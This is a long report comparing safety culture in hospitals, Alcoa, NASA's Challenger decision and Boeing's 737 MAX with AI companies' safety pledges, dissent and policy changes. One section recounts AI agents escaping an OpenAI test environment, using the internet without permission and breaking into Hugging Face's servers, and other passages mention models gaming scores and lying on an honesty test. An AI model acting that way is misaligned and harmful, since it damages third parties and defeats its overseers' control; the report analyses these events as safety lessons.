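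The first study may also have been too optimistic. It had no comparison group, so any other improvements in those hospitals over the same months would have been credited to the checklist. Complications fell at all eight sites, but the fall was statistically significant at only three, and the fall in deaths at the four hospitals in richer countries, from 0.9% to 0.6%, could easily be chance. AHRQ PSNet, a patient safety site run by a US government agency, describes a European study in which patients were less likely to die where surgeons used checklists, but notes that using a checklist may simply be a sign of a well-run hospital. Delivered safety effort probably explains some of the difference between the eight hospitals and Ontario, but nobody measured that effort the same way in both places, so we can't say how much.

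### What the immediate boss does

English intensive care units all had the same national guidance, but their staff worked under different bosses. A junior doctor told Dixon-Woods and colleagues that trainees do what the consultant (the senior doctor) tells them, "probably without exception". The trainee had put in central lines with only gloves for protection, because one consultant did it that way and would make the rest of the day miserable for anyone who objected.

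In another unit, nurses could order junior doctors to put on a gown and mask because everyone knew that the lead consultant would back them. The consultant who led the transformed unit had nurses watch consultants' technique too, in front of the juniors. But one consultant's support might not be enough. One nurse described how difficult it was to have one consultant in favour of the programme and six who thought it was rubbish.

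Employees are thought to form their sense of what their organisation really rewards, known as safety climate, by watching their supervisors. Most rarely see the chief executive make a decision, but they see their own supervisor make dozens, and they learn most from those where safety and output conflict. If a supervisor praises careful work all week and then tells the team to skip a check on Friday to meet a deadline, the team learns that the deadline matters more. Another supervisor in the same company, under the same written policy, may postpone the deadline, and that team will learn that safety matters more.

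Zohar and Luria (2003), in *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior*, tested whether changing what supervisors do would change what workers do. They worked only with supervisors, giving them regular feedback on how often they discussed safety with their workers, based on short interviews with those workers. The workers then behaved more safely and rated the safety climate higher. This is stronger evidence than a survey because the researchers intervened and observed the result, though safer behaviour does not necessarily mean fewer serious accidents.

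In *Workplace Safety*, Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009) pooled earlier survey studies covering many workplaces. They found that a work group's shared safety climate was more strongly linked to accidents and injuries than any other factor they examined. Workers' own knowledge and motivation were most strongly linked to how safely they behaved.

Many surveys ask about safety climate and injuries at the same time, which makes a correlation between them hard to interpret. An injury in March may lead a worker to say in a December survey that the boss doesn't care about safety. This would produce a correlation even if the boss's attitude had no effect on accidents. A gloomy worker may also rate the climate as worse and report more injuries. Researchers can reduce these problems by measuring the climate first, averaging the answers of a whole team, and counting later injuries from official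 records. Even then, dangerous work could cause both the low scores and the injuries, which is why experiments with supervisors are useful.

### Paul O'Neill at Alcoa

The best-known claim that a leader can change safety throughout a large company concerns Paul O'Neill, who became chief executive of the American aluminium producer Alcoa in 1987. O'Neill told investors that worker safety would come first. The heads of Alcoa's business units had to report injuries to him promptly, with a plan to stop them happening again. To do that, they needed plant managers to tell them about injuries quickly, and the plant managers needed the same from supervisors. Managers at each level could therefore expect their own boss to ask about injuries.

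Alcoa's rate of lost-workday injuries fell by almost 90%, from 1.86 per 100 workers in 1987 to about 0.2 in 2000, according to widely quoted figures. Injury rates also fell across American manufacturing in the 1990s, but much less steeply, so the general trend can explain only part of Alcoa's improvement.

The record is the company's own count, and a count of lost workdays can fall if managers give injured people light duties instead of sending them home. Reporting was also still unreliable after nine years of pressure from the top. In 1996 O'Neill dismissed a senior executive who had not told head office that fumes had made workers ill at a plant in Mexico. The dismissal showed other managers that O'Neill was serious about the rule.

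Alcoa is also famous because it succeeded. Other chief executives have announced that safety comes first, and business writers have little reason to cover those whose companies' injury rates stayed the same. Alcoa is therefore good evidence that an order from the top can work when the leader keeps asking about it for years, but it is little help in estimating how often such orders succeed.

### Growth and belief inside AI companies

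There is nothing comparable to the hospital studies for AI companies. We have only testimony from a few insiders and arguments about how such companies might behave, none of which measures how staff beliefs affect safety work.

The most concrete explanation from insiders is fast growth. Willison (2025), a blog, summarises the recollections of Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who spent just over a year at OpenAI. The company grew from 1,000 people to 3,000 in that time, so at least two thirds of the staff at the end had joined after him. According to TechSpot's *Former OpenAI staffer reveals culture of secrecy, speed, and X obsession*, French-Owen thought growth at this speed breaks everything, including communication, reporting and management.

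An OpenAI researcher made a similar point in an online discussion of why AI companies take risks that their staff might dislike. In their experience, maintaining a culture takes constant effort in any company with more than ten people, and OpenAI had roughly doubled every year. New arrivals from Google or Amazon tended to group with former colleagues from those companies and keep working as they had there. Trainees in the English hospitals learned the real rules from a consultant, but at a company that doubles every year, at least half the staff have been there for less than a year, and the manager they learn from may also be new.

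The researcher also thought it very hard for leaders to make employees believe something. Heads of AI companies have said publicly that their technology could cause human extinction, yet many of their employees may not take this seriously. This did not surprise the researcher, since for most people a job is just a job, and few Amazon employees have strong opinions about the future of delivery drones. Another participant objected that many of OpenAI's early staff did have strong opinions about the danger, and that a good number of them left.

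The researcher agreed that people who worry most about extinction often refuse to join OpenAI, and that those who do join often become stressed or feel sidelined and leave. Suppose 20 of every 100 suitable candidates are seriously worried. If half of those 20 refuse to join, and half of those who join soon leave, five remain alongside the other 80. The worried share falls from 20% to about 6%, even though the company didn't screen out or fire anyone for their beliefs.

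A company could be irresponsible even if every one of its employees was responsible. Besides selective hiring, this could happen because people fail to coordinate. Suppose 100 engineers all want to delay a risky launch, but each would refuse to work on it only if at least 30 others did the same, since an engineer who refuses alone may lose their job without stopping the launch. If each expects fewer than 30 others to refuse, nobody refuses and the launch goes ahead. Keeping teams apart makes this more likely, because the engineers have less chance to find out that they agree.

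The argument shows only that such an outcome is possible, as its author said. The researcher's testimony counts against the crudest version, in which companies fire people who act on their fears. The researcher knew of only one dismissal at OpenAI that might fit that description, and thought the circumstances were complicated.

Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, is much more hopeful about employees' power. It argues that so few people can build the best models that losing them could be fatal to a company. Staff have already used this power to oppose military contracts and to bring back a chief executive whom the board had fired. The last example shows that they can coordinate quickly, but not whether they would do so to delay a product. The commentary also accepts that a single employee may be unable to stop a release, that leaders control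 the budgets, and that people who resign in frustration are replaced.

Staff may not want to stop the release. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that many employees think their own company would use power more responsibly than the rival that would replace it. They might therefore support a risky launch for the sake of safety, because it keeps their company in business. Employees at several competing companies seem to believe this about their own employer, and they can't all be right. But where they do believe it, helping them coordinate would not slow the launch.

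## Why do known warnings fail to change decisions?

People in charge can hear a warning and still carry on. They may believe they have already dealt with the danger, or want more proof than anyone can give them. Sometimes the warning stops at a manager who considers the matter closed. All three happened before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

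Two booster rockets, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments, helped lift each shuttle. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint between segments against hot gas, with the second as a backup to the first. On the cold morning of 28 January 1986, both rings in one joint failed. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into flight, and all seven astronauts died.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan went through NASA's records and found a long series of earlier decisions that had each seemed reasonable. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes how engineers repeatedly saw a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, studied the evidence and officially accepted the risk, after which NASA flew again.

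Hot gas first damaged one of the shuttle's booster O-rings on the second flight, in November 1981, eating about 0.05 inches into it. The design didn't allow for any damage. But engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, cut pieces out of other rings, tested them, and found that a ring would still seal with almost twice that much missing, so they concluded that they had a safety margin. When the damage reappeared in 1984, they compared it with that margin instead of the original design, and it looked acceptable.

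Each safe landing seemed to confirm their analysis. The damage got worse, and they accepted that too. On a flight in April 1985, gas burned through the first ring in a joint near the nozzle and damaged the second. NASA responded with a launch constraint, which formally bars flights until somebody has dealt with a problem. But NASA's booster manager waived it before every later flight, including Challenger's last.

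Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance: a departure from a safety norm comes to seem acceptable because nothing has yet gone wrong.

The 24 earlier flights were weak evidence of safety. If each had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, NASA would have had a 38% chance of getting through all of them (0.96²⁴ ≈ 0.38). Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while its working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100.

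### The night before the launch

On the evening of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned how cold the night would be and feared that the rubber rings would be too stiff to seal. In a teleconference with NASA, Thiokol recommended against launching with the rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at any earlier launch. It expected the rings to be at about 29°F (−2°C) in the morning.

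NASA's managers attacked the engineers' reasoning, with some justification. The worst leak past a first ring had occurred at 53°F, but another had occurred at 75°F, and the engineers had no tests that quantified the effect of cold. Thiokol's managers asked to confer in private. One of them told the head of engineering to put on his management hat, and the managers reversed the recommendation without their engineers' agreement.

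Normally a contractor had to convince NASA that a launch was safe. Roger Boisjoly, one of the contractor's engineers, later testified that on the night before the Challenger launch, the engineers had to prove that it was not. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) attributes the reversal to production pressure from a launch schedule that had already slipped several times.

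The records contained better evidence than the engineers presented. They had concentrated on the flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear pattern, and the commission later added the flights without damage. All four launches at 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is

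7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21 ≈ 0.003,

or about 1 in 300. This is partly hindsight, because the commission knew that cold mattered and could choose where to draw the line. But it suggests that the engineers could have come much closer to the proof NASA wanted, using data that they already had.

### Did the managers know?

The officials with the final say over the launch never heard about the argument. The managers on the teleconference considered the matter settled once Thiokol changed its recommendation, and they saw no need to report it. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that safety information gets lost through an organisation's division of labour and reporting lines without anyone intending to hide it. Each level of NASA summarised its findings for the one above, so a problem that had occupied engineers for weeks might reach the top as a line or two describing it as resolved.

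The presidential commission was troubled that managers at the NASA centre responsible for the boosters seemed inclined to contain serious problems instead of reporting them to their superiors. A House of Representatives committee thought the main problem was years of poor technical decisions about the joints by senior people at NASA and Thiokol, rather than poor communication.

Vaughan began her research expecting to find misconduct, with managers acting as "amoral calculators" who knowingly took a serious risk with the crew's lives to stay on schedule.

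But if the managers were calculating, they did it badly. No shuttle flew again for 975 days after the accident, so even a manager who cared only about the schedule should have waited a day if waiting lowered the chance of a disaster by more than about 0.1 percentage points. A manager who put the total risk of disaster at 1 in 100,000 had no such reason to wait. The launch makes more sense if the managers believed it was safe, as Vaughan concluded.

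The schedule could still have done harm. A manager who badly wants to launch will look harder for flaws in an argument for delay, and may end up sincerely believing that it is safe to launch. Vaughan accepts that NASA was under production pressure, and argues that the pressure affected decisions mainly by shaping what people there took for granted. A selfish manager might also have accepted more risk than my 975-day comparison allows, because an accident harms the whole programme, while one person may get the blame for a delay.

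### Boeing's 737 MAX

NASA both flew the shuttle and decided whether it was safe to fly. Airliners have an outside regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but it leaves much of the checking to the manufacturer's own staff. This arrangement failed with Boeing's 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

As Barkett and colleagues recount, after Airbus announced a new competitor, Boeing modified the old 737 to make the 737 MAX because this was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft and spared airlines costly simulator training for their pilots. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. Boeing first meant MCAS to act only in rare situations, then gave it more power and let it depend on a single sensor. Someone judged each change acceptable. In both crashes,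 faulty sensor data made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not override it.

People at Boeing had noticed the danger. A House committee that investigated the crashes reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS acted wrongly in a simulator in 2012. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked by email whether one failed sensor could set off MCAS. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the simulator result.

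The FAA might have learned of it from the Boeing employees who did certification work on the agency's behalf. But Boeing paid their salaries, and in a 2016 company survey 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure. Inside the FAA, managers also overruled some of their own engineers who raised concerns about certification.

Boeing also argued from past success. According to Kroll and colleagues, it told regulators that the system's good performance on a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence. But the tanker's version compared two sensors, so its record was a poor guide to a version that relied on one.

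After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA had told pilots how to respond to the fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came about three months after the estimate.

Barkett and colleagues see the same drift at Boeing as at NASA, but the evidence of deliberate concealment is stronger at Boeing. A Boeing pilot, whom a jury later acquitted of fraud, had asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing stood to gain if regulators saw MCAS as minor, because that would help it avoid the simulator training.

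### Why staff keep quiet

Thiokol's engineers raised their concerns, but many people say nothing, and their managers may take the silence for good news. Amy Edmondson came across this problem in a 1996 study of medication errors in eight hospital units, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*. Recorded error rates were higher in units whose staff thought more highly of their manager and their teamwork, although Edmondson had expected better teams to make fewer errors.

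The likely explanation is that nurses in those units were more willing to talk about errors. Suppose one unit makes 10 errors and reports eight, while another makes 20 and reports four. The safer unit then appears twice as dangerous. To check, Edmondson sent in an observer who did not know the error rates. The units that this observer found most open tended to have the most recorded errors. The study covered only eight units and had no count of undetected errors, so we can't rule out that some of the good teams made more mistakes. But a low error count may partly reflect underreporting, as may low injury rates when workers earn a bonus for them.

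Staff often keep quiet even when nobody has threatened them. Detert and Edmondson interviewed employees of a large technology company and then ran surveys elsewhere for *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011). They identified five beliefs that lead people to censor themselves:

- The boss will take a suggestion as personal criticism.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- You should not go over your boss's head.
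- You should not embarrass your boss in front of others.
- Speaking up will damage your career.

People who held these beliefs more strongly were more likely to stay silent, even after the researchers allowed for other influences, such as how their current boss behaved. A new, more welcoming boss may therefore need a long time to change what staff expect. The surveys relied on people's own reports of when they stayed silent, and most of what they held back had nothing to do with disasters.

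Legal protection for people who report hazards addresses only the last belief. The demand for solid data may do more harm where disasters are rare, because often only the accident itself provides conclusive evidence. Thiokol's engineers spoke up without such evidence, and NASA's managers then held the lack of it against them. The engineers did obey the rule against going over people's heads, and none of them contacted the senior officials who could have stopped the launch.

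### From shuttles to AI companies

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are drifting in the same way. They name four causes: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy, and regulators who grow too close to the companies they oversee. AI companies are racing their rivals at home and in China. When they release a model and no catastrophe follows, they treat this as evidence that both the model and their tests are sound. Their safety teams work apart from the people who decide on launches, and the companies define and run most of the tests that are supposed to restrain them, much as Boeing checked its own aircraft.

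Barkett and colleagues have better evidence for some of these claims than for others. Outsiders can confirm from published policies that the companies largely test themselves. For structural secrecy, they point to safety researchers who resigned and complained publicly that their companies put products first. But people who make that complaint usually think the leaders heard the warnings and chose to go ahead, which fits the amoral calculator explanation better than structural secrecy.

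Deviance is also harder to define in AI. NASA's engineers started with a design that allowed no damage to the seals, so Vaughan could trace how far they moved from it. AI has few settled safety standards, and Barkett and colleagues note that industry practice then becomes the baseline. Until something goes wrong, it is hard to tell whether a company that drops a precaution is drifting towards disaster or has learned that the precaution was useless.

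Barkett and colleagues concede that their cases, which also include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, cannot show how often drift ends in failure. The case of GM's ignition switch has the same limit. NASA had also accepted the risk from hundreds of other parts whose failure could destroy a shuttle, and most of those parts never caused an accident. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies, which found similar dynamics in every industry it examined, including oil and gas, nuclear power and health care. If drift is so common, many organisations that drift must go years without a disaster, so finding it at an AI company is only a weak sign that one will follow.

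A better study would select the deviations before anyone knew how they turned out. Researchers could list every safety test that several companies shortened or waived in a given year, follow those decisions for five years, and compare them with decisions to run the test in full.

Kroll and colleagues put less weight on gradual drift and more on knowledge that nobody brings together, such as what scattered teams at NASA and its contractors knew about the O-rings. They expect IT workers to recognise the same preconditions around them, including a culture of "no bad news" and permanent rush. They may well be right, but they rely on readers' experience and don't show how many companies are like this.

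One of their own examples is a failure that had little to do with ignored warnings. The developers of a program that allocated health care to high-risk patients were explicitly concerned about bias, but they measured how ill patients were by the cost of their care. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on others with equivalent conditions, the program underestimated Black patients' needs. Making it easier for the developers to speak up might not have helped, since they were already worried about bias and still missed it.

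### What OpenAI's staff knew before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios) and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) give the dates, based on a report OpenAI published in August.

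| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw unusual activity, including agents using the internet when they were not allowed to |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to agents and let the test continue |
| 8–13 July | The main attack took place without OpenAI's knowledge |
| 17 July | A day after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI contacted it to ask whether OpenAI's own data were affected |
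| 19–20 July | A second alert led OpenAI to evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility |

On 17 July OpenAI approached Hugging Face as a customer and possible victim of the breach. The people handling its response had apparently not connected the breach with what their colleagues saw in May. This looks like structural secrecy, since the importance of one team's information depended on what another team was dealing with.

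The decision on 27 June is harder to explain that way, because the alert reached people who investigated it and judged that the test could continue. The main attack began 11 days later. OpenAI has since conceded that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. Staff may have mistaken the activity for a familiar problem, since models often find unintended ways to score well and OpenAI describes combating this as a constant effort. That would resemble NASA's treatment of the O-rings, but a single decision can't show that standards had slipped over time.

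Whether the on-call staff were unreasonable depends partly on how many false alarms they get. Suppose they receive 100 such alerts a year and stopping a test costs $50,000. Stopping every time would cost $5m a year, which is worthwhile if it prevents one breach a year that would do more than $5m of damage, even though the other 99 stops would achieve nothing. But the person on call would have to defend those 99 stops to colleagues who wanted their results, and might never find out which stop had prevented a breach.

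OpenAI let Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine what happened. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chain of thought, which METR called an excellent precedent. However, OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period covers the worst of the attack but neither of the earlier warnings, so we still depend on OpenAI's own account of why its staff did not act on them.

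### Dissent at OpenAI in autumn 2026

On 3 October 2026, *The Atlantic* published David Robinson's essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that Robinson had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches. He mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases systems and strengthens the safeguards when problems emerge. He argued that more powerful systems need precautions closer to those of nuclear power and aviation.

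Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes Robinson describing his colleagues as smart and hard-working people in a company that "sprints from one launch to the next". Robinson did not accuse them of bad faith, but he wanted several layers of backup so that one person's mistake could not lead to disaster. A Chinese account of his essay, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, adds that he knew of no colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. It also reports that, in an incident after the Hugging Face breach, monitoring raised an alarm but nobody stopped the training run for two and a half hours.

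OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It had done so that same week, shelving the launch of its Astra model after the model failed the company's own safety tests, so a warning did change the decision in that case.

Iterative deployment resembles normalisation of deviance, except that OpenAI adopted it openly as a policy. It is a sensible way to learn from failures that are small and easy to reverse. But Robinson thinks the failures won't stay small, and the Hugging Face breach supports his view. His broader judgement of the culture is harder to assess. He was well placed to see how OpenAI prepared its launches, but he is one witness, and staff who think the company is careful enough have no reason to write a resignation essay.

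By the time the essay appeared, OpenAI had also dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A spokesperson said they broke company policies and "the trust essential to our work" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The three gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. The Associated Press described the letter on 9 October in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (carried by ABC News, 2026).

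Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI had told him it fired him for how he communicated with them. Balesni had been working on OpenAI's commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI and, according to the letter, had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term interests. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not explain them further.

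Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can break a rule by sharing information for the sake of safety. To judge whether the dismissals were fair, outsiders would need to know what the three shared and what the rules allowed.

The three researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about their dismissals would discourage open disagreement about safety. Colleagues who know little except that three safety researchers lost their jobs may keep their own worries to themselves, even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. OpenAI could limit the damage by telling its staff exactly which rules the three broke, and how to take a concern to METR without breaking them. It could not easily measure the damage by counting the concerns staff raise because, as with Edmondson's nurses, a lower count might mean either fewer problems or more fear.

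## How much of their promised safety work do AI companies deliver?

AI companies have made detailed public promises about safety, so outsiders can compare what they promised with what they did. Companies have broken some of these promises and openly revised others. Some were worded too loosely for anyone to tell whether the company kept them. This comparison also misses costly safety work that a company did without promising it.

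### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. That computing power was potentially worth more than $1bn.

The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the other 25 or so members to different teams. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team, who said it never received close to 20%. It had to rely on OpenAI's ordinary quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled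 a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

*The New Yorker* reported in April 2026 that, according to four people who had worked on the team or closely with it, the team got 1–2% of OpenAI's compute. A researcher said most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. The blogger thezvi quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. In the quoted passage, it disputes only the researchers' belief that it kept better chips for work that made money.

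OpenAI could argue that it has not broken the pledge. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how to count the 20%. It might have meant 20% each year, or 5% a year for four years, or 1–2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under the last reading, the team was getting the right amount when OpenAI disbanded it, and the four years do not end until July 2027. OpenAI had also pledged the compute to the problem, not just to the team, and expected "many teams to contribute".

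The percentages are also shares of different totals. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and 200 by the following spring, 1–2% of the new total would be 2–4 units, less than the 5 due under the 5% reading and far less than the full 20. But if its compute had grown to 500 units, 1–2% would be 5–10 units, enough to satisfy the 5% reading.

Managers' reported remarks are stronger evidence against OpenAI than the numbers. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. She would have had little reason to say that if she had planned to supply most of the compute in the fourth year. OpenAI therefore probably broke the promise in substance, though the wording still allows it to deny doing so.

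Nearly all of this evidence comes from former or anonymous staff, who may have a grievance. But staff also had a reason to keep quiet, because OpenAI made departing staff sign agreements that let it take back their shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had not known about that provision and that the company had never enforced it.

Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had folded the researchers into its wider research arm. Working alongside the people who build the models may make it easier for safety researchers to get safeguards into them. But the reorganization does not explain why managers refused the chips while the team still existed. By then the pledge had already been useful to OpenAI as what Leike called "a pretty effective retention tool".

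### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required Anthropic to put matching safeguards in place, or pause a model's development and release, if the model became dangerous enough in certain ways. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

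After a year, Anthropic checked how well it had followed its own safety policy. Anthropic (2026) admits in its public log of changes to the policy that it finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, which can make a model look safer than it is. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy called for. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed at most a minimal risk, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. The missing margin might have mattered more than the three-day delay, because models can become more dangerous between tests.

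In May 2025 the policy led Anthropic to deliver a large amount of safety work, when it switched on safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for its new model, Claude Opus 4. The safeguards are meant to stop people using the model to help make weapons of mass destruction, and to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic's plans from October 2024 included programs that check users' requests and the model's answers as they appear, slower checks afterwards, and quick repairs whenever someone finds a way past the checks. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company started this work when its latest model did not yet need it.

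Anthropic applied the safeguards to Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. Its policy required them unless the company had determined that the model was well short of the danger threshold, and it had not. The company could have saved itself trouble by deciding that the model was safe enough, but it kept its promise.

However, Anthropic had made the promise easier to keep shortly before it switched the safeguards on. On 14 May, it narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop from stealing model weights. The earlier version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded sophisticated insiders in general, although a skilled employee with access is an obvious threat. Anthropic called this a minor revision and recorded it in the log.

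On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped the commitment to pause. It kept the ASL-3 safeguards but no longer promised security strong enough to keep out state-backed thieves, instead recommending this to the whole industry. It also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and added a public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals.

Anthropic mainly argued that if it paused alone, less responsible rivals would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also argued that its old policy had discouraged it from recognising danger. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, describing "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions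 under this pressure. GM's engineers had a similar incentive to classify stalling as a matter of convenience.

In one of those decisions, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. If it could, the old policy required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic judged that the model could not, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0 then replaced the threshold with a much higher one and dropped the requirement to write this explanation. Anthropic did publish a separately promised report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

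Critics disagree about whether version 3.0 broke a promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that it broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. But since the second version of the policy, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund think Anthropic let people believe the commitment was firmer than this. They still came to view the change fairly favourably, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one it would not follow.

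Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons, so this looks more like an openly revised promise than a broken one. But Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause because pausing would be expensive, which is when such a commitment is most valuable. In July 2024, critics Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient".

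Anthropic has delivered several things it promised under the new policy. In April it announced that it had launched a planned set of ambitious research projects, and in August it published a *Risk Report* (2026). According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed another goal on 6 October, almost three months early. It had built an in-house method that finds ways past its filters on chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for finding them. The October goal was a better test than the research launch, because a company can launch projects whether or not they will work. But Anthropic wrote both goals itself and decided when it had met them.

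### Rules that companies interpret for themselves

Gallagher works from records kept by the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. These are three of its cases:

| Company's rule | What it released | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| xAI: do not deploy a model that lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK | Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, a week after xAI published the rule in August 2025 | The model was for coding, so the limit did not apply |
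| OpenAI: add safeguards against misaligned behaviour if a model has high cybersecurity capability | GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026, with measures that OpenAI admitted might not appear to meet its standard | The wording was ambiguous, and the safeguards were only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods |
| Google: run new evaluations after a material increase in performance | An updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, in February 2026, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1% | The evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied; Google later added that it had run further tests |

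xAI's case is the clearest breach, because the rule contained a number and the model was well over it. The exemption for coding is also hard to justify. As Gallagher points out, the danger of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts on a computer than when it only talks. xAI had published the complete framework six months after its own deadline, following a draft that consisted largely of placeholders.

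A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, narrowly passed with a score of 49%. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but the comparison with the limit makes sense only if it is the rate of lying.) The pass could be luck. If the test had 1,000 questions, a model with a true lying rate of 51% would still score 49% or lower about one time in ten. More importantly, the limit allowed a company to release a model that lied almost half the time on the test.

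OpenAI's case depends on how one reads its framework, though two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. OpenAI also said it had no robust way to evaluate whether a model could act autonomously for long periods. If so, it exempted GPT-5.3-Codex on the grounds that the model lacked an ability OpenAI could not reliably test for. No independent body could settle the dispute before the release.

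At Google, the missing item was a published report. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, so people used that model for seven days while Google pointed them to tests of its predecessor. Even if that is right, Google may have done all the testing on time and only published the results late.

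The Midas Project looks for violations, so its cases, like GM's, cannot tell us how often companies follow their rules.

The law may also encourage companies to promise less. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1m for each violation of that framework. The fines are small for these companies, but a company is harder to fine if its framework is vague. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with it. This framework sets out levels of risk but does not tie binding safeguards to them. Anthropic kept its more detailed promises in its voluntary policy, which it could rewrite in February without breaking the law.

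### Ratings and headcounts

The most thorough comparison of the companies' promises is by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. They published each of the 780 scores with the passages and reasoning behind it.

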